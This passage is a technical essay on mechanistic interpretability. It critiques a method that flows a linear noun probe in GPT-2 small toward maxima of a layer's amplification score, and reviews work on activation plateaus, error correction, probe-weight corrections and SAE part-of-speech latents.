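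Other researchers have gotten similarly misleading results from GPT-2. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* describes an attempt to use a lens, which translates a layer's activations into predicted tokens. When the researchers kept only the lens's largest entries, it seemed to win at 7 of 11 layers. But only nine different tokens ever ranked first across all the prompts, and all nine were generic filler. The researchers traced these tokens to a few dimensions in which GPT-2 is known to have extremely large activations.

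The amplification score also sorts tokens by the size of a component, and three of its four maxima are associated with very common tokens: "the", whitespace and pieces of words. Whitening should reduce the influence of dimensions with extreme values, though a few huge activations can still distort the covariance matrix it relies on. Measuring how much of each maximum lies in GPT-2's known outlier dimensions would be a direct check. The abstract-noun direction needs this check too. It seems the least likely of the four to be an artefact of common tokens, but it lies on nearly the same axis as the direction for "the".

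## Does the network amplify its own features more than other directions?

Changing a probe to increase its amplification score can lead to a feature only if the network treats feature directions differently from other directions. There are theoretical reasons to expect this, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found a small effect of this kind in several language models larger than GPT-2 small. But when they searched for the directions with the strongest effect, they mostly found ones that don't otherwise behave like features. That result is preliminary, but it's a bad sign for any method that looks for features by maximizing a score.

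### Why overlapping features call for error correction

Superposition lets a network store more features than it has dimensions. The network can also compute new features from the stored ones without separating them first, which is called computation in superposition. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a layer that computes AND for every pair of m on-or-off features, such as "noun" AND "in a question". With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons. The paper's construction connects each neuron to a random set of features, and the neuron fires when at least two of them are on. Averaging the outputs of the neurons connected to both features in a pair gives the AND of that pair. The number of neurons then grows roughly as m^(2/3) rather than m², if only a few features are on at once.

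Each neuron also responds to other pairs in its selection, so every reading is slightly wrong. These errors are tolerable in one layer, but the next layer computes with them, and they can grow exponentially with depth. If each layer tripled an error of 0.01, the error would exceed a signal of 1 after five layers.

Hänni and colleagues therefore add error-correction layers, which push each value back towards a whole number. They use a staircase function, one step of which is

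round(x) = 3·ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(x − 2/3).

Values below 1/3 become 0 and values above 2/3 become 1. With such layers in between, a network of width d can keep computing with about d^1.5 features through many layers. For GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, that would be around 21,000 features, but the result leaves out constants and logarithmic factors that could change the number a lot.

A layer like this has to respond differently to feature directions than to other directions. Suppose we add a vector of length 1 to an activation in which a noun feature is off. If the vector points along the noun direction, the noun reading goes from 0 to 1, and rounding preserves the change. If it points in a random direction, its component along any one feature is typically about 0.04, so each reading rounds back to its old value.

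The construction shows that a network could compute this way, but it isn't evidence that trained language models do. It also assumes that features are binary and rarely on. A "noun" feature fits the second assumption badly, because almost any text is full of nouns. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that their way of looking at networks "could turn out to be thoroughly confused".

They also show that even a layer with random weights makes the ANDs of its input features readable, so here too a working probe isn't evidence that the network uses what the probe detects. Error correction is a more promising clue to what a network uses, because a layer can do only a limited amount of it.

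*In search of natural features* uses a counting argument to limit how many independent directions a layer can clean up. If a layer can clean up k directions, then for any subset of them, some other layer of the same size cleans up that subset and sets the rest to zero. That requires 2^k different layers, but a layer with N weights of b bits each has only 2^(bN) possible settings. So k can't exceed bN, which means each direction takes up at least one bit. According to the post, Adler and Shavit showed that one bit per direction is also nearly enough when features are sufficiently sparse. Storing features without cleaning them up takes far less capacity, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

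If a layer strongly denoises many independent directions, training has devoted capacity to them, presumably because this improved the model's predictions. I think this is a reasonable argument for looking at denoising, but we can infer little from it about any single maximum.

 

The amplification score has high points on the sphere for any weights, even random ones. A direction can also improve predictions without matching any concept a person would name.

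### Activation plateaus

In the first tests of this theory in a language model, researchers moved activations and measured how much the output changed. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small in random directions. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. The region around a real activation where predictions barely change is called an activation plateau. When they started from an artificial activation, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the predictions changed right away.

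Later work found the same pattern in other set-ups. *Activation Plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) describes how, as one input is blended into another, the output changes little for most of the way and then switches suddenly. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that activations assembled from SAE latents lack the plateaus that real activations have, so a plausible-looking sum of latents doesn't reproduce whatever GPT-2 corrects towards.

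Error correction would produce plateaus by removing small disturbances, but plateaus could also have other causes. In a comment on the 2024 report, LawrenceC argued that the results would follow even without superposition, as long as the model behaves correctly on ordinary text and represents features as directions. Heimersheim agreed that the experiment couldn't establish superposition, but replied that something in the network still has to suppress the disturbances.

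For the noun probe, it matters more whether moving along feature directions leaves the plateau sooner than moving along other directions. Heimersheim and Mendel had no known features to test, so they moved from one real activation towards another, since the difference between the two should involve relatively few features. This changed the output sooner than moving towards an artificial activation.

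This comparison was flawed because both kinds of direction subtract the original activation, so moving along them erases what the model had computed for that token as well as adding something new. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) instead used the difference between two unrelated activations, and averaged over about 2 million tokens. The gap between real and artificial directions almost disappeared. Heimersheim then added a note to the earlier report saying he was less confident in its result on sensitive directions.

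Lee and Heimersheim also tested SAE latents, which changed the output more than uniformly random directions did. Compared with artificial directions with realistic covariance, the latents had a larger or smaller effect depending on the SAE's type and sparsity. Latents from sparser SAEs had more effect, which might only mean that they lie closer to the directions along which activations vary most. These tests used layer 6 of GPT-2 small, apparently the same layer as the noun-probe experiment, and gave no clear evidence that the network amplifies feature directions more than other directions there.

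### Comparing directions with their mixtures

The 2024 experiments compared how strongly the output responds to different directions. This makes it hard to separate features from directions along which activations simply vary a lot. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim got around the problem in 2026 by comparing pairs of directions with mixtures of the same two directions. Their main experiments used Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, and went as follows:

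1. Take the activation a at layer 2 for the last token of a five-token text.
2. Rotate it by an angle α towards a direction d without changing its length: a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · |a| · d. Here d has length one and is perpendicular to a.
3. Run the remaining layers and measure how far the activation at the second-to-last layer has moved. Take the median over 30 texts.
4. Find the smallest α at which this distance passes a threshold. This is the plateau-breaking angle.
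5. Repeat for mixtures of two perpendicular directions, cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂, with φ between 0 and 90 degrees.

The threshold is half the smaller of the two directions' maximum responses, so both directions are sure to reach it.

Let α₁ and α₂ be the plateau-breaking angles of the two pure directions. Each mixture then gives a point with coordinates

x = sin α cos φ / sin α₁ and y = sin α sin φ / sin α₂.

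Dividing by the pure directions' angles puts those directions at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fit a superellipse, x^p + y^p = 1, to all the points and report the exponent p.

At p = 2 the curve is part of a circle, so every mixture breaks the plateau at the same rescaled distance as the pure directions, and the original pair can't be distinguished from its mixtures. When p is above 2, the curve bulges outwards and mixtures need a larger push. For an even mixture (x = y), the push is larger by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p), which is 1 at p = 2 and approaches 1.41 as p goes to infinity. In that limit the curve becomes a square, and each direction has a separate threshold.

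The experiment tested three kinds of candidate feature. Contrastive directions are differences between the mean activations on two sets of matched texts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". SAE latents were drawn from the 33 most active on a sample of web text. MELBO directions are those that change a later layer's activations the most. The controls were principal components, random directions and "random-difference" directions, each the average of 30 differences between randomly paired activations.

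| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6.2% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3.3% |
| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 0.5% |

The last column, calculated from the formula above, shows that the effect is small. Even for contrastive directions, an equal mixture needs a push only about 6% larger than a pure direction does.

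The contrastive result is still convincing as a difference between groups. Random-difference directions are the strictest control, because they come from real activations in almost the same way as contrastive directions and lack only a shared concept. Their interval doesn't overlap with the contrastive one. The MELBO result is much weaker, since its interval nearly reaches 2 and overlaps with the intervals of all three controls.

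The contrastive result also held for other layers, thresholds, measures of response and sources of text, and for five more models: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. The mean p stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 throughout. When the researchers gradually rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

None of this directly covers the noun probe. GPT-2 wasn't among the six models, and the 33 contrastive concepts included natural languages, programming languages, gender, wealth and verb tense, but not whether a word is a noun. One could easily build a contrastive direction for nouns and measure its p against other directions.

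### How large would p be for a true feature?

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked their method on the small denoising network from *A tale of three theories*. They gave it 1,024 neurons and 4, 8 or 16 times as many features. True feature directions had a p between 3 and 3.4, with the highest values in the network with the most features. When they rotated the directions away from the features, p fell towards 2, as it had in the language models.

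In the toy network, a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to a true feature (about 37 degrees away) had a p between 2.3 and 2.6. The researchers suggest that contrastive directions in language models may likewise be imperfect copies of features that have a higher p. This is possible, but the language-model results would look the same if the true features had a p of 2.4. The toy network has two layers, binary features and an unusual nonlinearity, and the researchers don't put much weight on its exact values.

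### Other explanations for the plateaus

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim discuss two other explanations for their results. One is that plateaus might reflect a general robustness that training produces, without any mechanism for cleaning up features. They reply that their main finding doesn't depend on what causes the plateaus. Candidate features still have a p above 2 and the controls don't, so the network responds differently to the two groups.

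The other explanation is that real activations lie on or near a curved surface, often called the data manifold, that has fewer dimensions than the full space. Later layers might push a disturbed activation back onto this surface without using any fixed set of feature directions. The researchers acknowledge that this would also fit their observations.

The random-difference control doesn't rule it out. A contrastive direction for gender points from one kind of real text towards another, so moving along it may keep an activation close to the surface, whereas an average of 30 unrelated differences doesn't point towards any particular kind of text. So the two directions could have different values of p because of where real activations lie, even if the network amplifies neither as such.

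*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives more evidence of correction, but it is compatible with the manifold explanation. The researchers passed circles of activations through blocks of layers in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models and measured where the layers bring neighbouring points on the circle closer together and where they spread them apart. Real activations lie in regions where the layers spread points relatively little, which the study calls attracting basins. These are regions of activation space, unlike the basins of the probe flow, which are sets of starting directions.

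On a circle through two real activations, a barrier of high spread usually separates them, whereas artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones usually share a single basin. The barrier's height alone distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC between 0.94 and 0.98, depending on the model (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Artificial activations also shrank at many layers where real ones grew, but this difference faded as they passed through more layers, which looks like gradual correction.

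Finlayson and colleagues then used the basins to improve steering. In Llama, activations from English, Chinese and Greek text fell into separate basins. To steer from English to Chinese, they chose a strength for each token that would move its activation to the lowest point of the neighbouring basin. On web text, the share of next tokens that were not Chinese fell to 6.6%, from 8.2% with the best fixed strength they had found on Wikipedia text. The share of Chinese tokens rose from 74.8% to 77.9%. The gains are modest, but they provide evidence, which maps of activation space alone couldn't, that the basins affect what the model does.

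Attracting basins are better evidence for error correction in general than for the noun-probe method. A network can pull activations towards particular regions without amplifying the same direction for every token. The amplification score averages over tokens along one fixed direction, so it could obscure or miss this effect.

### Why a high score doesn't identify a feature

If p separates candidate features from controls, searching for directions that maximise it might find features without labels. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried this and found directions with a high p that didn't otherwise behave like features. They tentatively conclude that a high p is necessary for a direction to be a feature but not sufficient. They give no numbers and call the work preliminary, but this is their most relevant finding for the noun probe, because the flow is also a search for a maximum.

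The result is less surprising once we count directions. Suppose a network has 20,000 features, all with a high p, and compare them with a billion other well-separated directions. If just one in a thousand of those also has a high p, that makes a million, and only about 2% of all high-p directions are features. The controls couldn't have ruled this out, since the random-difference set, for example, contains only 40 directions. An optimiser is also especially likely to find these exceptions, because it keeps going as long as the score rises.

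It is uncertain how far this carries over to the amplification score, because the two measures differ. The exponent p is defined for a pair of directions and depends on large rotations and on all the later layers. The amplification score is defined for a single direction, depends on tiny changes in one MLP layer, and counts only the part of the output along that direction.

The amplification score and the test with mixtures can disagree completely. Suppose a layer rounds perfectly and has perpendicular features whose readings are all close to 0 or 1. Any small enough change to an activation disappears, so the gain is 0 for large and small signals alike, and the amplification score is 0 in every direction. The flow would have no gradient to follow, even though the layer corrects errors perfectly. The test with mixtures would still pick out the features. Under the same threshold rule, an even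 mixture of two features that are off would need a push about 28% larger than either one alone, which corresponds to a p of about 7.

Measuring only one layer may be a problem in real networks too. Finlayson and colleagues found barriers between real activations when they looked across several layers, but for single layers they found no significant difference between real and artificial activations in how much the layer spreads neighbouring points. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured as many layers downstream as they could, because plateaus become more pronounced with distance. If error correction is spread over many layers, the layer-6 MLP might do only a small part of it for any given feature.

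The LessWrong post *In search of natural features* tried to connect the two measures directly, using directions that maximise or minimise the amplification score in an early layer of GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model. Moving activations along pairs of these directions gave plateaus that were far from circular and not convex. The post presents this as further evidence that the model treats the directions as special, but allows that PCA might explain part of it. A superellipse with p above 2 is always convex, so these plateaus have a different shape from the ones around contrastive directions. The post doesn't report a value of p for them.

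So the failed search for high-p features doesn't prove that climbing the amplification score also fails. But the post's results are similar, since SAE latents aren't maxima and the author suspects that most of the four maxima aren't features. Being a maximum is therefore weak evidence that a direction is a feature, and the abstract-noun direction needs other evidence.

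## Does the end point tell us what the probe was reading?

If the flow runs to completion, we learn very little from the end point, because there are only four possible end points and very different probes can reach the same one. It is still reasonable to move a probe before interpreting it, because a well-trained probe usually points in a different direction from the feature it detects, and a flow might undo this.

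### Why a good probe points away from its feature

As in the determiner example, a good probe turns away from its feature to cancel interference, and it can turn a long way. Suppose the activations for nouns and for other tokens form two bell-shaped clouds with means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes the spread within each cloud. The log of the odds that an activation x belongs to a noun is then

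−½(x − μ₁)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ₁) + ½(x − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ₀) + constant.

When we multiply this out, the two terms in xᵀΣ⁻¹x cancel, which leaves

(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹x + constant.

Logistic regression models the log odds as w·x + b, so with enough data it finds

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

The factor Σ⁻¹ shrinks the parts of μ₁ − μ₀ that lie along directions where activations vary a lot for other reasons.

In a two-dimensional example, nouns differ from other tokens by one unit along (1, 0). An unrelated feature varies along (0.6, 0.8) with a variance of 4, and noise adds a variance of 0.1 in every direction. The covariance matrix has diagonal entries 1.54 and 2.66 and off-diagonal entries 1.92, so the formula gives w ∝ (2.66, −1.92), or about (0.81, −0.59) when scaled to length one. The probe is 36 degrees from the noun direction and 89 degrees from the direction of the unrelated feature.

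The tilt makes the probe much more accurate. If half the tokens are nouns, the tilted probe classifies 90% of tokens correctly, while a probe along the noun direction gets 66%.

Neuroscientists see the same effect in brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of one sensor that picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another that picks up only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second reading from the first, so the second sensor gets as large a weight as the first, although it carries none of the signal.

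*Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) concludes that the interfering signal largely determines the direction of a linear model's weights. In two dimensions with almost no noise, it determines the direction completely, except for its sign, because the probe has to be perpendicular to the interfering feature wherever the noun direction points.

The tilt can be much larger than 36 degrees in real language models. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained 150 probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each probe predicted whether an activation from the model's step-by-step reasoning would produce the right answer when inserted into a run that answers directly. The median cosine between a probe's weights and a corrected direction, explained below, was 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen, which correspond to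 angles of about 73 and 77 degrees.

In the best case for flowing, the noun probe starts at an angle to the network's noun feature because training tilted the probe to cancel interference. The layer amplifies the noun feature, so the flow turns the probe back to it. In the one-gate layer described earlier, with the same step size, three steps would take a probe from 36 degrees away to within 2 degrees of the gate.

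This explanation holds only if the noun feature is an amplification maximum. Otherwise even a flow that started exactly at the feature would leave it, as flows from SAE latents did in the post. The tilt also has to be small enough that the probe starts in the feature's basin. A probe that starts 75 degrees from its feature could easily be closer to some other direction that the layer amplifies.

### Two cheaper corrections

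One simpler way to undo the tilt, used by Haufe and colleagues, is to multiply the probe's weights by the covariance matrix of the activations, Σ. In the example, with w = (2.66, −1.92), the first entry of Σw is 1.54 × 2.66 − 1.92 × 1.92 = 0.41, and the second is 1.92 × 2.66 − 2.66 × 1.92 = 0. The result points exactly along the noun direction, (1, 0). Using the covariance of all the activations together instead of the covariance within each class changes only the length of the result.

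The corrected vector is the covariance between the activations and the probe's output. It describes how the whole activation tends to change as the output increases, and so shows what the probe responds to in ordinary data, whereas the weights only show how to compute the output.

Haufe and colleagues simulated 64 sensors recording a mix of a weak signal, a strong distractor and random noise, and repeated this 100 times. The corrected vectors correlated with the signal's true pattern at between 0.96 and 0.99. The raw weights correlated with it at between 0.44 and 0.76, depending on how the researchers penalised large weights during training.

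The other correction doesn't require a trained probe. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) use the difference of the two class means, μ₁ − μ₀, which they call a mass-mean probe. In the example, this difference is again (1, 0), because the interfering feature is unrelated to the label and averages out. To get an accurate classifier later, one can multiply the difference by Σ⁻¹, which recovers the tilted probe.

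For the ideal probe, the two corrections agree exactly, since ΣΣ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) = μ₁ − μ₀. Mehrafarin and Konstas found that they also nearly agree in practice, with a median cosine of 0.99 between them across 150 probes. Both corrected directions were also more stable than the weights. When the researchers trained each probe five times on overlapping data and compared the two least similar versions, the median cosine was 0.82 to 0.84 for the weights and 0.99 for either correction.

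That instability matters for a flow. A cosine of 0.82 is an angle of about 35 degrees, so two noun probes trained on mostly the same text could start in different basins and end at different maxima. Many researchers nonetheless use a probe's normalised weights as a concept's direction. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for steering and tunes the penalty on large weights to make the direction more stable. The difference of means was still more stable on average across layers, though it was about 7 percentage points less accurate as a classifier.

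Agreement between two statistics doesn't show that either one matches what the network uses, but steering gives some evidence on this. Marks and Tegmark shifted activations in Llama 2 models to make them treat false statements as true, and true ones as false. They scored each shift from 0 (no effect) to 1 (as confident as for statements that had the other truth value). In the 13-billion-parameter model, with directions found from statements about cities, the difference of means scored 0.77 and 0.90 on the two shifts, while the logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and 0.19. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were much closer, and logistic regression did better on one of the two shifts.

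Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a series of directions running from the tilted probe to the difference of means, in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They set the strength of each push so that every direction disturbed unrelated text equally. The best direction for probing was always nearer the tilted probe, and the best for steering was nearer the difference of means. For truthfulness, the best probe changed the models' answers only 21–64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, so how much using an uncorrected probe weakens steering depends on the concept.

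These corrections set a high standard for a flow, because they take one pass over the activations and don't require a threshold, a step size or a stopping rule. GPT-2 small is also an easy case for them, because a corpus like the one in Riemenschneider's slides would give about 20,000 training words for 768 dimensions. Sadeghi and Becker had fewer examples than dimensions, so they had to adjust the covariance matrix before they could invert it.

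Whitening makes the comparison even less favourable to flowing. In the post's main set-up, the ideal probe w becomes C^(1/2)w in whitened space when converted as a direction that reads activations, where C is the covariance matrix. As noted earlier, this is the direction of the whitened difference of means, so the tilt is gone before the flow starts. Mapping this starting point straight back to the original space as a displacement multiplies it by C^(1/2) again and gives Cw, which is the covariance correction.

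A correctly converted probe starts its flow at the answer given by methods that take less compute. If the noun experiment used the other conversion, or no whitening, there was still a tilt to correct, but multiplying by the covariance matrix would have corrected it too. In either case, the flow helps only if it ends closer to the feature than either correction does. One could check this in the small denoising network from *A tale of three theories*, where the true directions are known.

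### When features occur together

Both corrections assume that the interfering features are unrelated to the label. Nouns and determiners break this assumption. In the earlier example with 1,000 test tokens, 80 of the 250 nouns follow a determiner, or 32%, against 30 of the 750 other tokens, or 4%. Let n be the noun direction and d the direction for "the previous token was a determiner", and give both features a strength of 1 when they are on. The difference of means is then

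μ₁ − μ₀ = n + (0.32 − 0.04)d = n + 0.28d.

With n·d = 0.3 as before, the difference of means is 14 degrees from n. If the determiner feature is three times as strong, the angle is 33 degrees. If the network has no noun feature, the difference of means is 0.28d, which points in the determiner direction, but the experimenter would still label it "noun".

Multiplying the ideal probe by the covariance matrix gives the difference of means, which is the same wrong answer. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) points out that this correction is also limited because it depends on the weights only through the probe's predictions. Two probes that make the same predictions get the same corrected direction, even if they compute those predictions from different parts of the activation.

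The uncorrected probe can do better here. If the network has a noun feature and there is little noise, training makes w almost perpendicular to d, so the probe's reading depends almost entirely on the noun feature, even though its corrected direction points partly at determiners.

*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) describes a clear case of mixed directions in image models. "Beard" and "necktie" often occur together in a collection of celebrity photographs, and the directions found for the two concepts are similar. According to *ICON decomposition* (2026), steering an image generator towards "necktie" also adds facial hair such as a moustache. The first paper's remedy is to push the directions closer to perpendicular, which would be wrong for n and d if the network really stores them with a dot product of 0.3.

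Language models show the effect too. Marks and Tegmark built one direction from text with likely and unlikely endings and no factual statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, this direction shifted judgements of truth by 0.70 and 0.54 on their scale, more than the logistic regression direction trained on true and false statements about cities. The test statements were translations of Spanish words, and their truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95.

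*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that probes identified concepts about equally well until the correlation between two concepts in the training data reached 0.5, and then got worse. In the 1,000-token example, the correlation between being a noun and following a determiner is 0.39, which is below 0.5, but nouns also correlate with capital letters, particular endings, positions in the sentence and much else, all at once.

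If we know which property is causing the problem, we can hold it fixed. For example, comparing nouns that follow a determiner with adjectives that follow one removes d from the difference of means. This doesn't help with correlated properties nobody has thought of.

A flow therefore has the best chance of beating methods that take less compute when features are correlated. The text affects the amplification score only through which tokens pass the threshold and how the neurons respond to them. If the layer had one gate for nouns and another for determiners, a flow could in principle separate the two features even if the gates often opened on the same tokens. Starting from n + 0.84d, the three-times-as-strong case, it would have to correct the probe's direction by 33 degrees. But each feature would need its own maximum, and the post found only four maxima for the whole layer.

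### What four end points can tell us

A full flow ends at one of only four maxima, so its end point carries at most two bits of information about the probe. Identifying one latent among the roughly 25,000 in GPT-2's layer-6 dictionary takes about 14.6 bits.

Suppose we train five probes, for nouns, verbs, the past tense, positive sentiment and French text. If each one ends at one of the four known maxima, at least two must end at the same one. For the 33 concepts that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested, at least nine probes would share a maximum. We couldn't tell those probes apart by their end points, even if they were all accurate and read quite different things.

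In the earlier version of the experiment, which had around 100 maxima, the end point could convey up to 6.6 bits. If every latent flowed to one of those maxima, the average basin would still contain about 250 latents. Using that version would also make the probe's apparent meaning depend on which version of the score we chose.

The end point conveys at most two bits on average, and reaches that limit only if probes end at all four maxima equally often. If 70% of probes ended at abstract nouns and 10% at each of the others, the end point would convey 1.4 bits on average, and a result of "abstract nouns" would convey only half a bit.

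We can roughly estimate how much the noun result should change our minds. Suppose we start out thinking the probe is equally likely to read a noun feature or something else, and suppose, generously, that a probe reading a noun feature always flows to the abstract-noun maximum. If a quarter of other probes also end there, the result raises the probability of a noun feature from 50% to 80%. If 70% of them do, the probability rises only to 59%. The post doesn't report this share, so we don't know which figure is closer.

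The end point does give some evidence of what the probe was reading. The noun probe ended at the one maximum whose label mentions nouns. It could have ended at whitespace or in the middle of words, which would have been hard to explain. If the four maxima were equally common end points, this match would happen by chance one time in four.

### Nouns, or anything except "the"?

The estimate above combines all the alternatives, but one of them could lead to the abstract-noun maximum almost every time. The "the" maximum lies almost opposite abstract nouns, so a direction that simply gives "the" a very low reading points close to the abstract-noun maximum. A probe with no information about nouns could start there and would probably flow to that maximum.

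This is an inference from the reported angles, since the post doesn't describe flowing such a probe. But there is good reason to expect a real noun probe to include a component of this kind. "The" is the most common word in English, so a probe that wrongly classified it as a noun would make many errors.

The probe's component along the abstract-noun direction can affect the flow even if it is small. A cosine of 0.2 with that direction would be more than five times the typical value for a random direction. The rest of the probe could contain everything it had learned about nouns but lie in parts of the space where the score is nearly flat. The flow would then follow the small component and discard the rest.

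A verb probe or an adjective probe also has to reject "the", so either might end at abstract nouns. If a verb probe did, nobody would take that as evidence that it reads nouns.

In this explanation the determiner is the current token, whereas in the earlier example the probe detected a trace of a determiner before the noun. If the network stores that trace near the direction for "the" itself, the trace would tend to push the probe the other way, so the two effects could partly cancel. Which effect is stronger would depend on the text and on how the experimenter chose the non-noun tokens. For example, rejecting "the" wouldn't help a probe trained only to separate nouns from verbs.

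The top tokens for the abstract-noun direction's neighbour, such as God, democracy and bananas, all commonly appear without "the". This suggests another version of the explanation, in which the axis may have less to do with abstractness than with articles, with "the" at one end and nouns used without an article at the other. A few words from a neighbouring direction are weak evidence, but the pattern also fits the author's remark about nouns for kinds of thing, since English usually names kinds without an article, as in "bananas are yellow".

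In the bigram experiment, the "the" maximum survived but the abstract-noun maximum did not. If the abstract-noun maximum were only the reverse of "the", it should have survived too, so it probably reflects something more than the absence of "the". The noun probe might still have reached it only because the probe rejects "the", since what a maximum represents doesn't settle why a particular probe flows there.

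### Stopping the flow early

A short flow avoids the two-bit limit because its result still depends on where it began. In the one-gate layer, take two probes that both start 60 degrees from the gate but have nothing else in common. Their remaining parts are perpendicular, so the cosine between them is cos² 60° = 0.25. The flow turns each probe towards the gate without changing the direction of its remaining part, and we can follow the angle between the probes using the earlier table:

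| Step | Angle of each probe to the gate | Angle between the two probes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0° | 76° |
| 2 | 48.3° | 64° |
| 4 | 29.4° | 41° |
| 6 | 5.7° | 8° |

After two steps, the probes have moved towards something the layer amplifies but are still easy to tell apart. After six, they are nearly the same vector. The useful range is somewhere in between, but the method doesn't show where to stop. If the flow is too short, it returns roughly the original probe, with most of its tilt, and if it runs too long, it returns the maximum.

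Stopping at the step where the vector comes closest to an SAE latent would mean taking the answer from the SAE's dictionary, which we could have compared with the corrected probe directly, without any flow. The rule would also be awkward to apply to nouns, which have no obvious latent.

The post reports only that short flows often work, "though not always". Even if 80% of flows worked, a fifth of probes would end up in the wrong place, and the post gives no way to tell which ones.

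Experimenters would probably catch failures that look absurd, such as a noun probe that moves towards whitespace. They would be less likely to catch a noun probe that moves towards a direction for words that follow "the", because its top tokens would mostly be nouns and it would look like a success.

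## Is there a single noun feature to find?

Asking whether the abstract-noun maximum is the noun feature assumes that GPT-2 small has exactly one noun feature. The LessWrong post takes it as known that SAEs contain no noun latent, but it calls this folklore, and its only reference is a surname that a language model suggested.

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) tested the idea directly in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, though on one SAE for a much larger model, Llama-3-8B. They used a corpus of about 252,000 words, each labelled with one of 17 parts of speech. For each part of speech, they trained a probe on the SAE's latents and ranked the latents by their weight in the probe. They then counted how many of the top latents were needed for 95% of the words in that class to activate at least one of them.

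The 17 groups contained 498 of the SAE's roughly 131,000 latents in total. Open classes, such as nouns and verbs, tended to need larger groups than closed classes, such as determiners, which have only a few members. A classifier that used only these 498 latents was 87% accurate in cross-validation, about as accurate as one that used all of the latents, so the SAE does contain information about part of speech.

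But the groups weren't very specific. On held-out text, roughly three or four of the 17 were active on a typical word. In short test sentences such as "There is a dog", an active group matched the word's part of speech only 19% of the time, partly because some latents respond to the first token of any sentence.

This supports the folklore, with two reservations. A latent active on 90% of nouns would have needed others to reach the 95% target, so a large group doesn't rule out one fairly good noun latent. The activations also came from just before the model's output, whereas the noun probe apparently used activations from the middle of GPT-2.

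### Nouns or content words?

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense latents, which they define as those active on more than 10% of tokens. These are a more promising place to look for a noun latent, which should be dense because nouns are common. They ran Google's Gemma 2 2B on 10,000 sentences (about 200,000 tokens) from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English with grammatical labels. For each dense latent, they measured how well a token's part of speech predicts whether the latent is active.

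Their measure was the AUC, the same quantity as the AUROC used earlier for barriers between activations. It is the chance that a predictor gives a higher value to a random positive case than to a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Here a positive case is a token on which the latent is active, and the predictor is simply whether the token belongs to a class. The AUC then reduces to

AUC = ½(1 + a − b),

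where a is the share of the latent's active tokens that belong to the class, and b is the same share among its silent tokens.

No single part of speech gave a high AUC. The researchers then merged nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into one class of "meaningful words", usually called content words. This class reached an AUC of about 0.8 for many dense latents in early layers. Nouns and proper nouns together also predicted fairly well, while verbs, articles and prepositions did worse.

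An AUC of 0.8 for content words doesn't rule out a noun latent by itself. Suppose 500 of 1,000 tokens are content words and 250 of those are nouns. Imagine one latent that is active on 80% of content words and 20% of other tokens, and another that is active on 80% of nouns and 4% of everything else. Their AUCs would be:

| Latent | Predicted from "noun" | Predicted from "content word" |
|---|---|---|
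| Content-word latent | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Noun latent | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The two latents look almost the same in the last column. The merged class predicted many of Gemma's dense latents better than narrower classes did, which suggests that these latents track content words.

Dense latents also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, in both GPT-2 and Gemma. In one pair from Gemma's layer 2, one latent is active on content words and the other on proper nouns and function words such as "the", "in" and "a". This resembles the abstract-noun maximum in GPT-2, which lies almost opposite "the". That maximum could be one end of an axis that separates content words from function words. The noun probe may end there because nouns are the most common content words.

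The comparison is only suggestive. The part-of-speech latents in Gemma are mostly in layers 0 to 4, and the directions that dense latents cover change considerably by the middle of the model. Sun and colleagues also found a layer-3 latent that responds selectively to proper nouns, so a model can represent both content words in general and particular kinds of noun.

### How an SAE can miss a noun feature

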